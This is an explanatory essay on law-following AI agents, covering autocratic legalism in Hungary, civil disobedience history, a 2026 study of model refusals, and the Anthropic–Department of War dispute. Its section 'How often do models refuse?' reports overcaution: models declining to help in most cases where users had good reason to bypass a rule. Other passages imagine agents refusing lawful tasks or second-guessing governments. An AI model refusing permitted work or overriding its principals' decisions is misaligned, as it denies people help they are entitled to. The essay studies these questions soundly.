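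But Fuller also thought that ordinary private law had suffered no comparable damage, which is hard to reconcile with courts treating Jews as legally dead under the Civil Code. Some terrible laws are also orderly. Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act openly and published it, and marshals enforced it as written. Hart had warned that a legal system could apply "hideously oppressive" laws with complete impartiality. An agent that looked only for legal disorder would have helped return Sims to slavery.

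In a decent country, the easiest protection against mistakes is to pass each flagged command to a person. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the broader test flags 1,094 of 100,000 commands. At ten minutes each, one person could check them all in about 182 hours, and most wrong refusals would then cause only a short delay.

Under a murderous government, the official who checks an AI agent's work may approve everything. A developer can prepare for this by having the agent hand the task over to the official, not just ask for permission. An official who still wants a deportation list then has to compile it by hand, which is slower, and the official might also refuse to do it.

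## What if those in power change the law to suit themselves?

Most people who read the Fugitive Slave Act today can see that it was unjust. But a government can take over the courts with a law that seems routine, such as one that lowers the retirement age for judges. An AI agent that refused only illegal or monstrous orders would help it do so.

In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist and legal scholar at Princeton, describes how elected leaders use their mandate and formally valid legal changes to remove the checks on their own power. A law-following agent would refuse to help a leader cancel an election or stuff ballot boxes because both are illegal, but having parliament rewrite the election rules may be legal.

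The political scientist Javier Corrales had already used the phrase in 2015 for Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. The encyclopedia entry *Autocratic legalism* quotes Scheppele's summary of his account, in which Chávez gained new powers through laws he pushed parliament to pass, reinterpreted existing laws to suit his goals, and failed to enforce laws that stood in his way.

A law-following AI can refuse to act on a twisted interpretation, but a new statute simply becomes part of the law that it follows.

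### Hungary after 2010

Scheppele's main example is Hungary. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in parliament. The parliament has only one chamber, and a single two-thirds vote there could amend the constitution, so Fidesz could change any law. Suppose law-following AI agents had been doing the legal and clerical work in the ministries.

An AI agent asked to start work on a new Hungarian constitution in spring 2010 might have refused on legal grounds. A clause from 1995 required four-fifths of the members of parliament to agree on the drafting procedure first, though lawyers disagreed about whether it was still in force. In July, Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to delete the clause. The agent would then have had no legal reason to refuse, and in April 2011 parliament adopted a constitution that only the governing side supported.

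Hungary's new constitution left many subjects to "cardinal" laws, which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. Hungary had used supermajority laws before, but OSW (2026), a Polish research center, describes the cardinal laws as one of the main instruments that protected Fidesz's political legacy. An AI agent that used the law as its moral floor would have drafted them without objection and later defended them. If an opposition party had won 60% of the seats and tried to change a cardinal law by an ordinary vote, the agent would have had to treat the attempt as illegal.

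Fidesz's cut to the judicial retirement age, from 70 to 62, was the step an agent had the best reason to refuse. Hungarian judges reached leadership posts late in long careers, so forcing out the oldest opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies, according to Scheppele. An agent that read only Hungarian statutes would have sent out the dismissal letters. But a European Union directive from 2000 bans age discrimination at work unless there is a good justification. The EU's Court of Justice had also ruled in 1989 that officials, as well as judges, must set aside national rules that conflict with a directive's clear requirements.

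To refuse on this ground, the agent would have had to reject the government's argument that judges should retire at the same age as other public employees. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in November 2012, but by then many judges had already left, and they had no general right to get back leadership posts that other judges now held. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) adds that in 2013 the government lifted the age limit for Constitutional Court judges, which let five of its preferred judges stay. Together, these changes show the government altering retirement rules to suit itself, though each could pass for ordinary pension policy.

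András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had publicly criticized the lower retirement age. The new constitution renamed his court, and the accompanying laws ended his term three and a half years early. They also required the next president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, so Baka's 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights didn't count. In 2016 that court ruled that Hungary had violated his freedom of expression and his right to challenge his removal before a judge. An AI agent running the payroll would probably have stopped his salary on the date the new law set.

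Parliament also cut the number of seats from 386 to 199, redrew the districts, abolished the second round of voting and gave winning parties a bonus for votes they hadn't needed. The table shows the results. The 2010 election was held under the old rules.

| Election | Winner | Share of votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
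| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 71% |

An agent would have had little reason to refuse this work either, because legislatures in many democracies redraw districts and many election systems favor the largest party.

### Hungary after 2026

In April 2026, Orbán's election rules gave his opponents the power to undo his system. Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 141 of 199 seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls the result a mirror image of 2022 and says Magyar has decided to turn Fidesz's own weapons against it.

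In June, Hungary's parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which in effect bars Orbán from returning, as Gizińska (2026) explains in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*. On July 13 it passed a much broader amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the vote. The amendment made Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, limited members of parliament to 12 years and cut short the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected. IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era* reports that the 12-year limit would prevent 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again.

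The government argued that officials chosen by the previous majority could otherwise paralyze the state. Fidesz called the changes "constitutional revenge". Human Rights Watch thinks the government has a mandate to repair the damage, but it objected that the public had only five days to comment and that the existing constitution already provided a way to impeach the president. It compared the new age limit for judges to the one Fidesz had introduced in 2011.

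Hungary's president, Sulyok, signed the constitutional amendment that removed him from office. He said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law (*Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, The Irish Times, 2026). A law-following agent in his position would also have signed it.

Magyar's changes do differ from Orbán's. The eight-year limit also applies to Magyar, and the judges of the Constitutional Court now choose their own president, although parliament still appoints the judges, as the Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out. Magyar has also promised wide consultation on a new constitution. According to *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026), a bill published in early December would set up a forty-member body that includes the opposition, universities and civil groups. The body would have no decision-making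 power, and the government would write the final text.

An agent that checked only votes and procedures would miss these differences, because both governments had the majority they needed. To help one and refuse the other, it would have to judge which was repairing democracy, and Hungarians disagree about that.

### The Enabling Act of 1933

Hungarian voters could still remove Orbán after 16 years, but German voters had no such chance after parliament passed the Enabling Act on March 23, 1933. The act, which passed by 444 votes to 94, let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution.

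Historians and lawyers still dispute whether the Enabling Act of 1933 was legal. The constitution required two-thirds of the members to attend and two-thirds of those present to agree. The government had arrested all 81 Communist members or driven them into hiding, but their absence didn't change the result, because the 444 votes in favor came from about 69% of all 647 members. A stronger objection is that Nazi stormtroopers were in the hall, threatening the members who did vote. The upper chamber also had to approve the act, and by then it included delegates from states that the Nazis had just taken over.

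An agent that judged the act for itself might have found it void for these reasons. But German courts treated it as valid, so an agent that relied on predictions of their rulings would have carried out the decrees that followed.

### When officials drag their feet

O'Keefe and colleagues call the state's reliance on a diverse and "imperfectly loyal" human workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny. They want law-following AI agents to preserve that safeguard by refusing illegal orders.

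But human officials also resist lawful orders. They can work slowly, ask for another legal opinion, tell a journalist or resign. An agent that is loyal within the law does none of this. Replacing officials with such agents would therefore remove the safeguard of officials' resistance whenever the government had changed the law first, and would give governments more reason to change it.

Suppose that a plan to take over the courts has to pass through 20 officials, and that each has a 5% chance of leaking it or refusing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

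1 − 0.95²⁰ = about 64%

Copies of one AI model would probably all make the same decision. If the model had the same 5% chance of refusing, the chance that any copy refused would stay close to 5%, and that chance would be zero if the model obeyed every lawful order.

Real officials don't decide independently, because they fear the same boss and watch what their colleagues do. The calculation also applies to good policies, so a new government with an honest plan to repair the courts would face the same 64% chance of a leak or a refusal. Tisza gave this kind of obstruction as a reason for acting quickly.

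Hungary's experience suggests that human reluctance is a weak safeguard against lawful orders, though not a worthless one. Orbán relied on human civil servants and still carried out what Scheppele calls an autocratic revolution "with exquisite legal precision". But Magyar, who finally beat him, came from inside the system. He had held senior posts at state-owned bodies, and his former wife had been Orbán's justice minister. He broke with Fidesz in February 2024, after Hungarians learned that the previous president had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. The president had the legal power to grant that pardon, so an AI agent held only to the law would have had no reason to object to drafting it, or to go on to lead an opposition party as Magyar did.

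### Following the constitution's principles

One way to protect against autocratic legalism is to bind AI agents to constitutional principles as well as current statutes. This fits Kolt and colleagues' argument from legitimacy, since a government's new statutes have a weaker claim to obedience if that government is destroying the democratic institutions that make law legitimate.

Such an agent would need Scheppele's distinction between legalism and constitutionalism. Under legalism, a law is valid if parliament followed the procedure for passing it. Under constitutionalism, the law must also respect principles such as independent courts and the voters' ability to replace their leaders. The agent could ask whether a new election law would make the government harder to remove, and refuse to help draft one that would.

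Scheppele acknowledges that sound democracies differ enormously in their institutions, and autocrats exploit this by copying one rule from each. Her example combines two election rules. American states often draw districts to favor a party, but the districts must have nearly equal populations. Germany has allowed districts to differ from the average size by up to 15%, but it distributes seats in proportion to the national vote, so the differences hardly matter.

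A hypothetical country copies both rules without the protections. It has nine districts with an average of 10,000 voters, and everyone votes. The governing party packs its opponents into three districts of 11,500 voters each, where it gets 10% of the vote. It gets 55% in the other six, which have 9,250 voters each.

Government votes: 3 × 1,150 + 6 × 5,087.5 = 33,975 out of 90,000, or about 38%

Government seats: 6 out of 9, or about 67%

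With 38% of the vote, the government could win enough seats to rewrite a constitution like Hungary's. It would need 40% if the districts were equal in size, so most of its advantage comes from where the borders are drawn. An agent that looked for a precedent for each rule would approve both. To object, it would have to judge the whole system, and reasonable people can disagree about when a system that favors the largest party becomes unfair.

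An agent that made such judgments would be acting as an unappointed constitutional court. Even real constitutions may offer it little to rely on. Huq and Ginsburg (2018) conclude that US constitutional safeguards against gradual democratic decline are weak, and that democracy's near-term prospects there depend more on political leaders and popular resistance.

### Fixing the law at an earlier date

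A developer could avoid some of these judgments by having agents follow the law on courts and elections as it stood on a particular date. Agents that followed Hungarian law as it stood in 2009 would have refused to apply Orbán's constitution.

But the agents would also have refused to apply Magyar's amendments, because these amend a constitution the agents don't recognize. Whoever chooses the date at which the law is fixed also decides which government's rules will last. If a ministry had first installed its agents in 2015 and fixed the law then, they would have gone on protecting Orbán's system after he lost.

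A more general problem with fixing AI agents to past law is that they would hold the living to rules made by people who have since died. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living. He used mortality tables to estimate that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. Few people would go as far as Jefferson, but agents fixed to the American election law of 1919 would still be turning women away from the polls in many states.

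A waiting period would be less drastic. Sweden normally amends its constitution only after parliament has approved the change twice, with a general election in between. If Hungarian agents had followed a similar rule, Orbán's constitution would have had to wait until after the 2014 election, held under the old voting rules. Magyar's July amendment would normally have to wait until 2030, and meanwhile judges loyal to Fidesz could obstruct the program he was elected on. That is a serious drawback, but a country might reasonably accept it to stop a single election from deciding everything.

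It would be better for a legislature to adopt the waiting period than for a developer to impose it. Hungarians never voted for Sweden's rule, and an American company that enforced it on their government would be changing their constitution without asking them.

### Sharing out the power to interpret

Agents could also take their interpretation of the law from several courts instead of one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a randomly chosen panel of judges, which would make it harder for a government to win by finding one friendly judge. How much harder depends on how many judges are already loyal to the government. The table is based on panels of three that decide by majority.

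| Judges loyal to the government | Chance of a loyal majority on the panel |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |

The panel works well while most judges are independent. Once most are loyal to the government, the panel is more likely to rule in its favor than a single randomly chosen judge would be. A government that can lower the judges' retirement age can increase the share of loyal judges.

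Courts outside the country are harder to capture, and both European courts ruled against Hungary. But they were slow: after losing his post, Baka waited more than four years for a final ruling. An agent can't delay every disputed order that long without halting the government. Someone also has to decide which court the agent follows when courts disagree.

In the United States, courts might not have the final say over the government's AI agents. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject such an interpretation, or whether this would intrude on the president's authority. If Congress couldn't require this, one office could decide what the law meant for every agent in the executive branch.

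### Standing aside

O'Keefe and colleagues also quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of how AI might develop. *AI 2027* proposes that in an ambiguous constitutional crisis, military AI systems could either follow their best interpretation of the law or stay out and leave the crisis to human soldiers. Staying out is attractive because an army of identical agents that backed the wrong side could quickly decide the outcome.

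This works better for an attempted coup than for autocratic legalism, which may never produce a recognizable crisis. Orbán's changes took years, and on most days an agent would have seen no reason to stop working.

Doing nothing also helps one side. Suppose Sulyok had refused to sign the July amendment, and the agents that publish Hungary's laws had done nothing until he and parliament agreed. He could have kept his job as long as he held out. If the agents ran the tax office or the pension system, a faction that wanted to bring down the government could provoke a dispute and wait for the money to stop.

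Standing aside also requires people who can take over. If an army's human soldiers have forgotten how to run its supply system, they can't take over in a crisis. A government that wanted this protection would have to keep training and paying people to do work that agents could do more cheaply, much as it pays reservists it hopes never to call up.

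## Would AI that never breaks the law slow moral progress?

Officials who resist lawful orders can slow a bad government, and people who break bad laws have sometimes got those laws changed. Critics of law-following AI worry that this kind of reform will become harder if people do most things through AI agents that refuse every illegal act.

Many of these reformers practiced civil disobedience, which is deliberate, conscientious lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy.

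### King, Rawls and their critics

In April 1963 a state judge in Alabama ordered civil rights leaders not to march in Birmingham without a permit, which the city did not intend to give them. Martin Luther King Jr. marched anyway, and the police jailed him. In his "Letter from Birmingham Jail," he replied to eight white clergymen who had called the protests untimely. He argued that people who break an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty, and that this shows respect for law. He added that a law that is fair as written can be applied unjustly, as when a city uses its permit rules to protect segregation.

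An agent that followed the judge's order would have refused to help organize the march. The US Supreme Court later upheld King's conviction for defying that order, 5–4, because he hadn't first asked a court to lift it. But in 1969 the Court threw out another leader, Fred Shuttlesworth's, conviction for marching without a permit, because the city's ordinance gave officials too much freedom to refuse one. So the agent would have been right that the march was illegal, although the permit rule behind the order was unconstitutional.

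The best-known definition of civil disobedience comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, a text from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes it as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political breach of law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. Protesters show their "fidelity to law" by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. Rawls was writing about nearly just democracies, and he thought civil disobedience was normally justified there under three conditions:

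- The injustice is serious and clear, as when a minority can't vote. (Tax laws usually don't qualify, because it is too hard to show that they are unjust.)
- The protesters have made normal political appeals in good faith, and these have failed.
- There aren't so many groups with equally good claims breaking the law at once that respect for the constitution collapses.

When these conditions hold, Rawls counts civil disobedience among the things that keep a constitution stable, along with elections and independent courts.

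The philosophers Kimberley Brownlee and Candice Delmas each reject some of Rawls's requirements for civil disobedience. Brownlee thinks protesters can act secretly if they take responsibility later, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about American surveillance. She also denies that civil disobedience has to be nonviolent. Delmas keeps more of the usual meaning of "civil", but argues that uncivil disobedience, which may be covert, evasive or offensive, can also be justified.

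This disagreement matters for AI because an agent that helped with everything Delmas defends would sometimes have to keep secrets from the police, while one that helped only with King's kind of protest would not.

### How breaking a law can change it

Lawbreaking can give a court a case to decide. Connecticut had banned the use of contraceptives since 1879, and in June 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to decide a lawsuit challenging the ban, mainly because the state hardly ever prosecuted anyone. That November, Estelle Griswold and a doctor, C. Lee Buxton, opened a birth control clinic in New Haven. The police soon closed it, and a court fined each of them $100. They appealed, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban. A law-following agent could have helped with the 1961 lawsuit, but not with running the clinic that led to the ruling.

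Lawbreaking can also show that a banned practice is harmless. Schneier on Security's *The Value of Breaking the Law* points out that Minnesota legalized same-sex marriage in 2013, although its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. If those laws had been impossible to break, voters could not have based their judgment on gay couples they knew in the state. The post makes the same argument about marijuana in Colorado and Washington, but that example is less convincing because illegal use also revealed some of the drug's harms, and voters could look at places that already tolerated it.

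Finally, widespread disobedience can make a law too expensive to enforce. In 1854, three years after marshals sent Thomas Sims back to slavery, officials in Boston arrested Anthony Burns, who had also escaped. A crowd attacked the courthouse and killed a guard. The government needed well over a thousand soldiers and militiamen to get Burns to a ship, at a cost usually estimated at about $40,000. The next year Massachusetts made such arrests much harder, and officials never returned another fugitive from Boston. Rawls's definition of civil disobedience excludes violence, so the crowd's attack is an example of what Delmas calls uncivil disobedience.

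### The arrest of John Lawrence

In September 1998, sheriff's deputies entered John Lawrence's apartment in Houston after a false report that a man there had a gun. They arrested Lawrence and Tyron Garner under a Texas law that banned sex between people of the same sex. The two men pleaded no contest. The fine was too small to allow an appeal, so their lawyers asked the judge to increase it, and he did.

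In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the Texas law by six votes to three. It also overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), which had upheld a similar Georgia law by five votes to four.

Neither man was protesting when the deputies arrived, so this wasn't civil disobedience. Dale Carpenter, a law professor who investigated the case for his book *Flagrant Conduct* (2012), even concluded that they probably weren't having sex. The lawyers needed a conviction, whether or not the men had broken the law.

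Many gay people lived openly while gay sex was still a crime, and their lawbreaking did more to change people's minds. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote in 1986, told one of his clerks, who was gay, that he had never met a homosexual. By 2003 it was much harder for a judge to believe he had never met one. The Court also noted that only 13 states still had laws against gay sex, down from 25 in 1986, and that those states rarely prosecuted consenting adults for what they did in private.

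An AI agent that obeyed Texas's ban on gay sex could still have drafted the appeal in Lawrence v. Texas. But a cautious agent might have refused to book a hotel room for two men if it knew they planned to have sex there. Refusals like that would have made it harder for gay people to live openly.

Other legal systems have reached the same result without a conviction. In 1981, Jeffrey Dudgeon won his challenge to Northern Ireland's ban on gay sex at the European Court of Human Rights, although prosecutors had decided not to charge him. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the federal parliament can ask the Constitutional Court to review a statute even if nobody has broken it. Where courts accept such challenges, reformers have less need for a test case, though they may still have to persuade the public.

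### Custers and the missing signals

In *The right to break the law?*, Custers (2023) argues that using technology to enforce the law perfectly would hold back its development, because lawmakers may miss signals that a rule is unfair or outdated.

He compares breaches of the law to genetic mutations. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but without them natural selection would have little to act on. Likewise, breaches give legislators and courts different ways of living to compare. His main example is blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed.

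Custers acknowledges that evolution doesn't always mean improvement. Denmark, for instance, repealed its blasphemy law in 2017 but banned the public mistreatment of holy books in 2023. The blasphemy example also shows the value of lenient officials more than that of lawbreakers. This fits his conclusion that police officers and judges should be allowed to depart from a rule if they explain why. He rejects a citizen's right to break the law because he thinks it would make rules pointless.

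Relying on officers to be lenient doesn't work very well for AI agents. An officer can be lenient only after somebody has broken the law, and an agent that refuses to help may stop the case from ever reaching an officer.

Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* describes a hope, like President Grant's, that strictly enforcing bad laws would get them changed. That hope is plausible for parking rules, which annoy people who vote, but much less so for segregation, because the people who suffered most from it often couldn't vote. Custers makes a similar point about apartheid in South Africa, where the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules themselves.

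Kolt and colleagues accept much of this worry about AI that always obeys the law. Citing the philosopher Seth Lazar, a co-author of the paper, they describe the "resistibility" of law as desirable. People can normally disobey a statute and take the consequences, which gives them some power over a government that ignores them. Kolt and colleagues add that AI systems that never resist the law, or never contest settled readings of it, might create even harder problems. Contesting a reading is usually legal, so an agent that strictly follows the law could still do so in court papers.

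Stanford CIS (2010) illustrates resistibility with two examples. If technology had made their offenses impossible, Rosa Parks would never have got to the front of the bus, and Henry David Thoreau, who went to jail in 1846 for refusing to pay a tax, partly in protest against slavery, would have had the tax taken straight out of his pay. But the same post also raises the question of whether we would make murder impossible if we could, and surely we would. The case for leaving laws breakable therefore applies only to laws that might be wrong, and somebody has to judge which those are.

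### Breaking the law, helping, and not getting in the way

Suppose a city lets landlords evict families for having children. After two years of petitions, some tenants decide to occupy the city hall lobby overnight, which is trespassing. Their AI agent could be involved in several ways.

| The agent's part | Example | Would a law-following agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks the law itself | It hacks the city's website and posts the tenants' demands | No |
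| It helps people break the law | It plans the occupation and books the buses | Usually not, because helping with an offense is often an offense too |
| It doesn't prevent the breach | It sees the plan in a tenant's calendar and doesn't call the police | Yes, because people seldom have a legal duty to report a minor offense |

The case for letting an AI break the law as a protest is weak, even if its cause is just. Rawls thought protesters must "pay a certain price" to convince others they are sincere. Martin Luther King Jr. went to jail for his protests. An AI can't go to jail, and deleting one copy leaves the rest running. Its developer could pay a fine, but then the protester would be a company, and a rich company may treat fines as a business expense.

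This objection is less decisive for people who don't think protesters have to accept punishment. The encyclopedia entry by Delmas and Brownlee mentions philosophers who think a state should not punish morally justified disobedience.

A bigger problem is that a model can have many copies, which tend to act alike. When four students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in February 1960, others had to decide for themselves whether to join. Within about two months the sit-ins had spread to more than fifty cities, and each new group was further evidence that people found segregation intolerable. If a million copies of one model broke a law together, they would be evidence of only one judgment, which could be mistaken. They could also cause the breakdown that Rawls's third condition is meant to prevent. Rawls was thinking of several wronged minorities protesting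 at once, and suggested that they coordinate to limit the total amount of protest. Copies of a model would tend to protest together, which would increase it.

These objections mostly don't apply to an AI that helps human protesters, such as the tenants occupying the lobby, because the protesters make the decision and face arrest. But it is hard to decide which protesters to help. In the summer of 1991, police in Wichita, Kansas, made more than 2,600 arrests of protesters, most of whom were blocking abortion clinics. Those protesters also believed they were fighting a grave injustice, and Americans still disagree about whether they were. An AI that helped only with good causes would be applying its developer's politics. It could avoid this by helping with every open, nonviolent protest, but then it would help block the clinics.

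A developer could avoid most of this by having agents give any group whatever help is legal. In the United States, an agent could explain the likely charges, find lawyers, raise bail money and write a speech defending the occupation, since the Constitution protects most advocacy of lawbreaking that doesn't incite people to break the law immediately. The tenants would have to book their own buses, but that is a small burden.

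The case is strongest for an AI that doesn't obstruct protesters, and a legal floor usually allows this. A developer would make a serious mistake if it went beyond that floor and had agents search users' messages for planned protests.

### How often do models refuse?

Current models already refuse many requests. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They had a model write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. The rule was fair in some requests, while in the others it was unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose it, was unfairly applied, or deserved an exception. Automated checks removed cases where a politically moderate person wouldn't immediately see the problem.

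The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. Another model, which wasn't told which system wrote each answer, judged whether the answer contained advice the user could act on. Two human reviewers agreed closely with those judgments on a sample of 200.

The models failed to help in 75.4% of cases where the user had a good reason to break the rule. The rate was still 59.6% after excluding requests that called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system.

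| | Helped when the user had a good reason | Helped when the rule was fair |
|---|---|---|
| All models, all cases | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| All models, no dangerous knowledge needed | 40.4% | about 7% |
| Grok 4, all cases | 58.0% | 33.5% |

The models distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent, but still didn't help most people who had a good reason for breaking one. Grok 4 helped far more often, largely because it was more likely to help with any request. The versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 helped with only 8% to 11% of the justified requests.

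The models often discussed what was wrong with the rule and still refused. The judging model counted such discussion in more than half of the refusals, though the human reviewers thought it overcounted.

These figures probably overstate how obstructive the models are. Pattison and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it offered sympathy and a lawful alternative, such as a complaint or a lawyer, but no way around the rule. For a tenant facing eviction, a free lawyer may be better than a way around the rule. The models also heard only the user's side, and real users sometimes make up the injustices they describe.

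The study isn't a direct test of law-following AI either, because governments made the rules in only about a fifth of the cases. The rest came from employers, landlords, schools, online platforms and others. A model that obeyed only the law would have had no reason to refuse many of these requests, because breaking a club's rules is rarely a crime. The refusals seem to come from safety training that discourages helping with rule-breaking in general. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the new ones may behave differently.

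### What if every tool refuses?

Defenders of law-following AI can reply that people remain free to disobey. King, Griswold and the Greensboro students broke the law without AI, and nobody proposes to stop their successors from marching. But those reformers relied heavily on tools, as the Montgomery bus boycott shows.

Police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks on December 1, 1955, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. That night Jo Ann Robinson, who taught at the local Black college, used its duplicating machine without the college president's knowledge to print tens of thousands of leaflets calling for a boycott. Black residents stayed off the buses for more than a year, and many traveled in a carpool of about 300 cars. In February 1956 a grand jury indicted more than 80 organizers under an old state law against boycotts.

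A duplicating machine works whether or not its user has permission, but an AI agent might have refused to print the leaflets for the Montgomery bus boycott on the college's paper. An agent that assigned passengers to cars might have stopped in February 1956, when prosecutors treated the boycott as a crime. The boycotters could still have walked, as many did, but the boycott would have been harder to sustain for a year.

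The defenders' best reply is that AI could also make lawful reform much easier. A federal lawsuit, *Browder v. Gayle*, ended segregation on Montgomery's buses in 1956. AI agents could help far more people bring such lawsuits, find other victims of the same rule and write to legislators. But lawbreaking also contributed to the lawsuit. One of its four plaintiffs, Claudette Colvin, was arrested at 15 for refusing to give up her seat, nine months before Rosa Parks refused to give up hers.

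How free people remain depends on whether they can still do things without an AI agent. Pattison and colleagues add that people have traditionally learned how to get around bad rules from each other on public forums. If people ask chatbots instead, and the chatbots refuse to answer, the forums will stop growing and there will be less advice to find.

A legislature that required all agents to follow the law could limit this damage by guaranteeing that people can still use simpler tools to print, send messages, make payments and travel without an agent's approval. The police could still arrest someone who used those tools to break the law, as they arrested King, and a court could then decide whether the law was a good one.

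## May an AI or its maker refuse what the law allows?

An AI that won't help people break a bad law may frustrate them, but they have a stronger complaint if it won't help with something legal. Some people would therefore bar both an AI and its maker from refusing legal requests on moral grounds.

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded something close to this from its suppliers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused, and the two have been in court since March.

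### How a floor becomes a ceiling

The argument for a ceiling starts from legitimacy, like the main argument for a legal floor:

1. Elected legislators have a better right than a company to decide what people may do.
2. If legislators leave something legal, they have decided that people may do it.
3. A company that refuses to help with it is overruling them.

Refusing to help with something legal doesn't overrule the legislators who allowed it. An American may legally publish a racist newspaper, and a printer may usually turn down the job, because the legislature left both of them free to choose. Often legislators haven't made a decision that could be overruled, because they never considered the matter.

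Legislators can take away the freedom to refuse, and sometimes do. American telephone companies must carry their customers' calls even if they object to what is said. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. Congress could write a similar rule for AI models, and there would be a case for one if a few companies controlled something that everybody needed. The argument from legitimacy would support obeying that rule once Congress had passed it, but it doesn't show that companies must act as if the rule already existed.

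### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

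In fall 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. Amodei's main objection to surveillance was that AI had made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", though he also worried that Claude might collect more than its user intended. The worry about reliability may fade as models improve, but the worry about the law gets worse because a better model can compile files on more people.

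On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable", but that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the company is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

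Amodei said on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI made its own deal with the Department hours later, Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports. OpenAI said the contract let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where the law or the Department's own policy required human control. Within days the company added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models on cloud servers and keep control of its safety software, instead of handing the models over.

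OpenAI said it opposed the same two uses as Anthropic, but the companies differed mainly over where to put the limit. On weapons, OpenAI's contract added little to existing rules, some of which the Department can rewrite, so any stricter limit would have to come from OpenAI's software. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called this arrangement "safety theater".

The deal supports part of each side's case. It shows that Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the military without a supplier, so Hegseth exaggerated when he called it a "veto". It also suggests that one company's refusal does little to protect the public if a competitor signs the same day.

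### What the courts decided

On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Under her ruling, the Department may stop buying Claude for the military and choose another supplier, as Anthropic had always accepted. But the Department may not respond to Anthropic's criticism of the government by labeling the company a national security risk, having other agencies cut it off and threatening its private customers.

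Lin's decision had three main grounds:

- The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects.
- It had given Anthropic no warning and no chance to respond, which violated the Fifth Amendment.
- The statute behind the designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage military systems. Lin held that Congress had aimed it at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms.

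The First Amendment part of the ruling depends on what Anthropic said in public, so supporters of the ruling are only nearly right when they say, as they often do, that the government can't punish a company for refusing. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin found that the government hadn't shown this, and so didn't have to decide whether the First Amendment protects a company that refuses and says nothing. A company that refused silently would have to rely more on Lin's reading of the statute, which Congress could amend.

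The Department had also excluded Claude under a different statute, passed in 2018. Anthropic challenged that decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., where a panel ruled for the Department two to one on September 25. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that statute or the Constitution. The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures, such as the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

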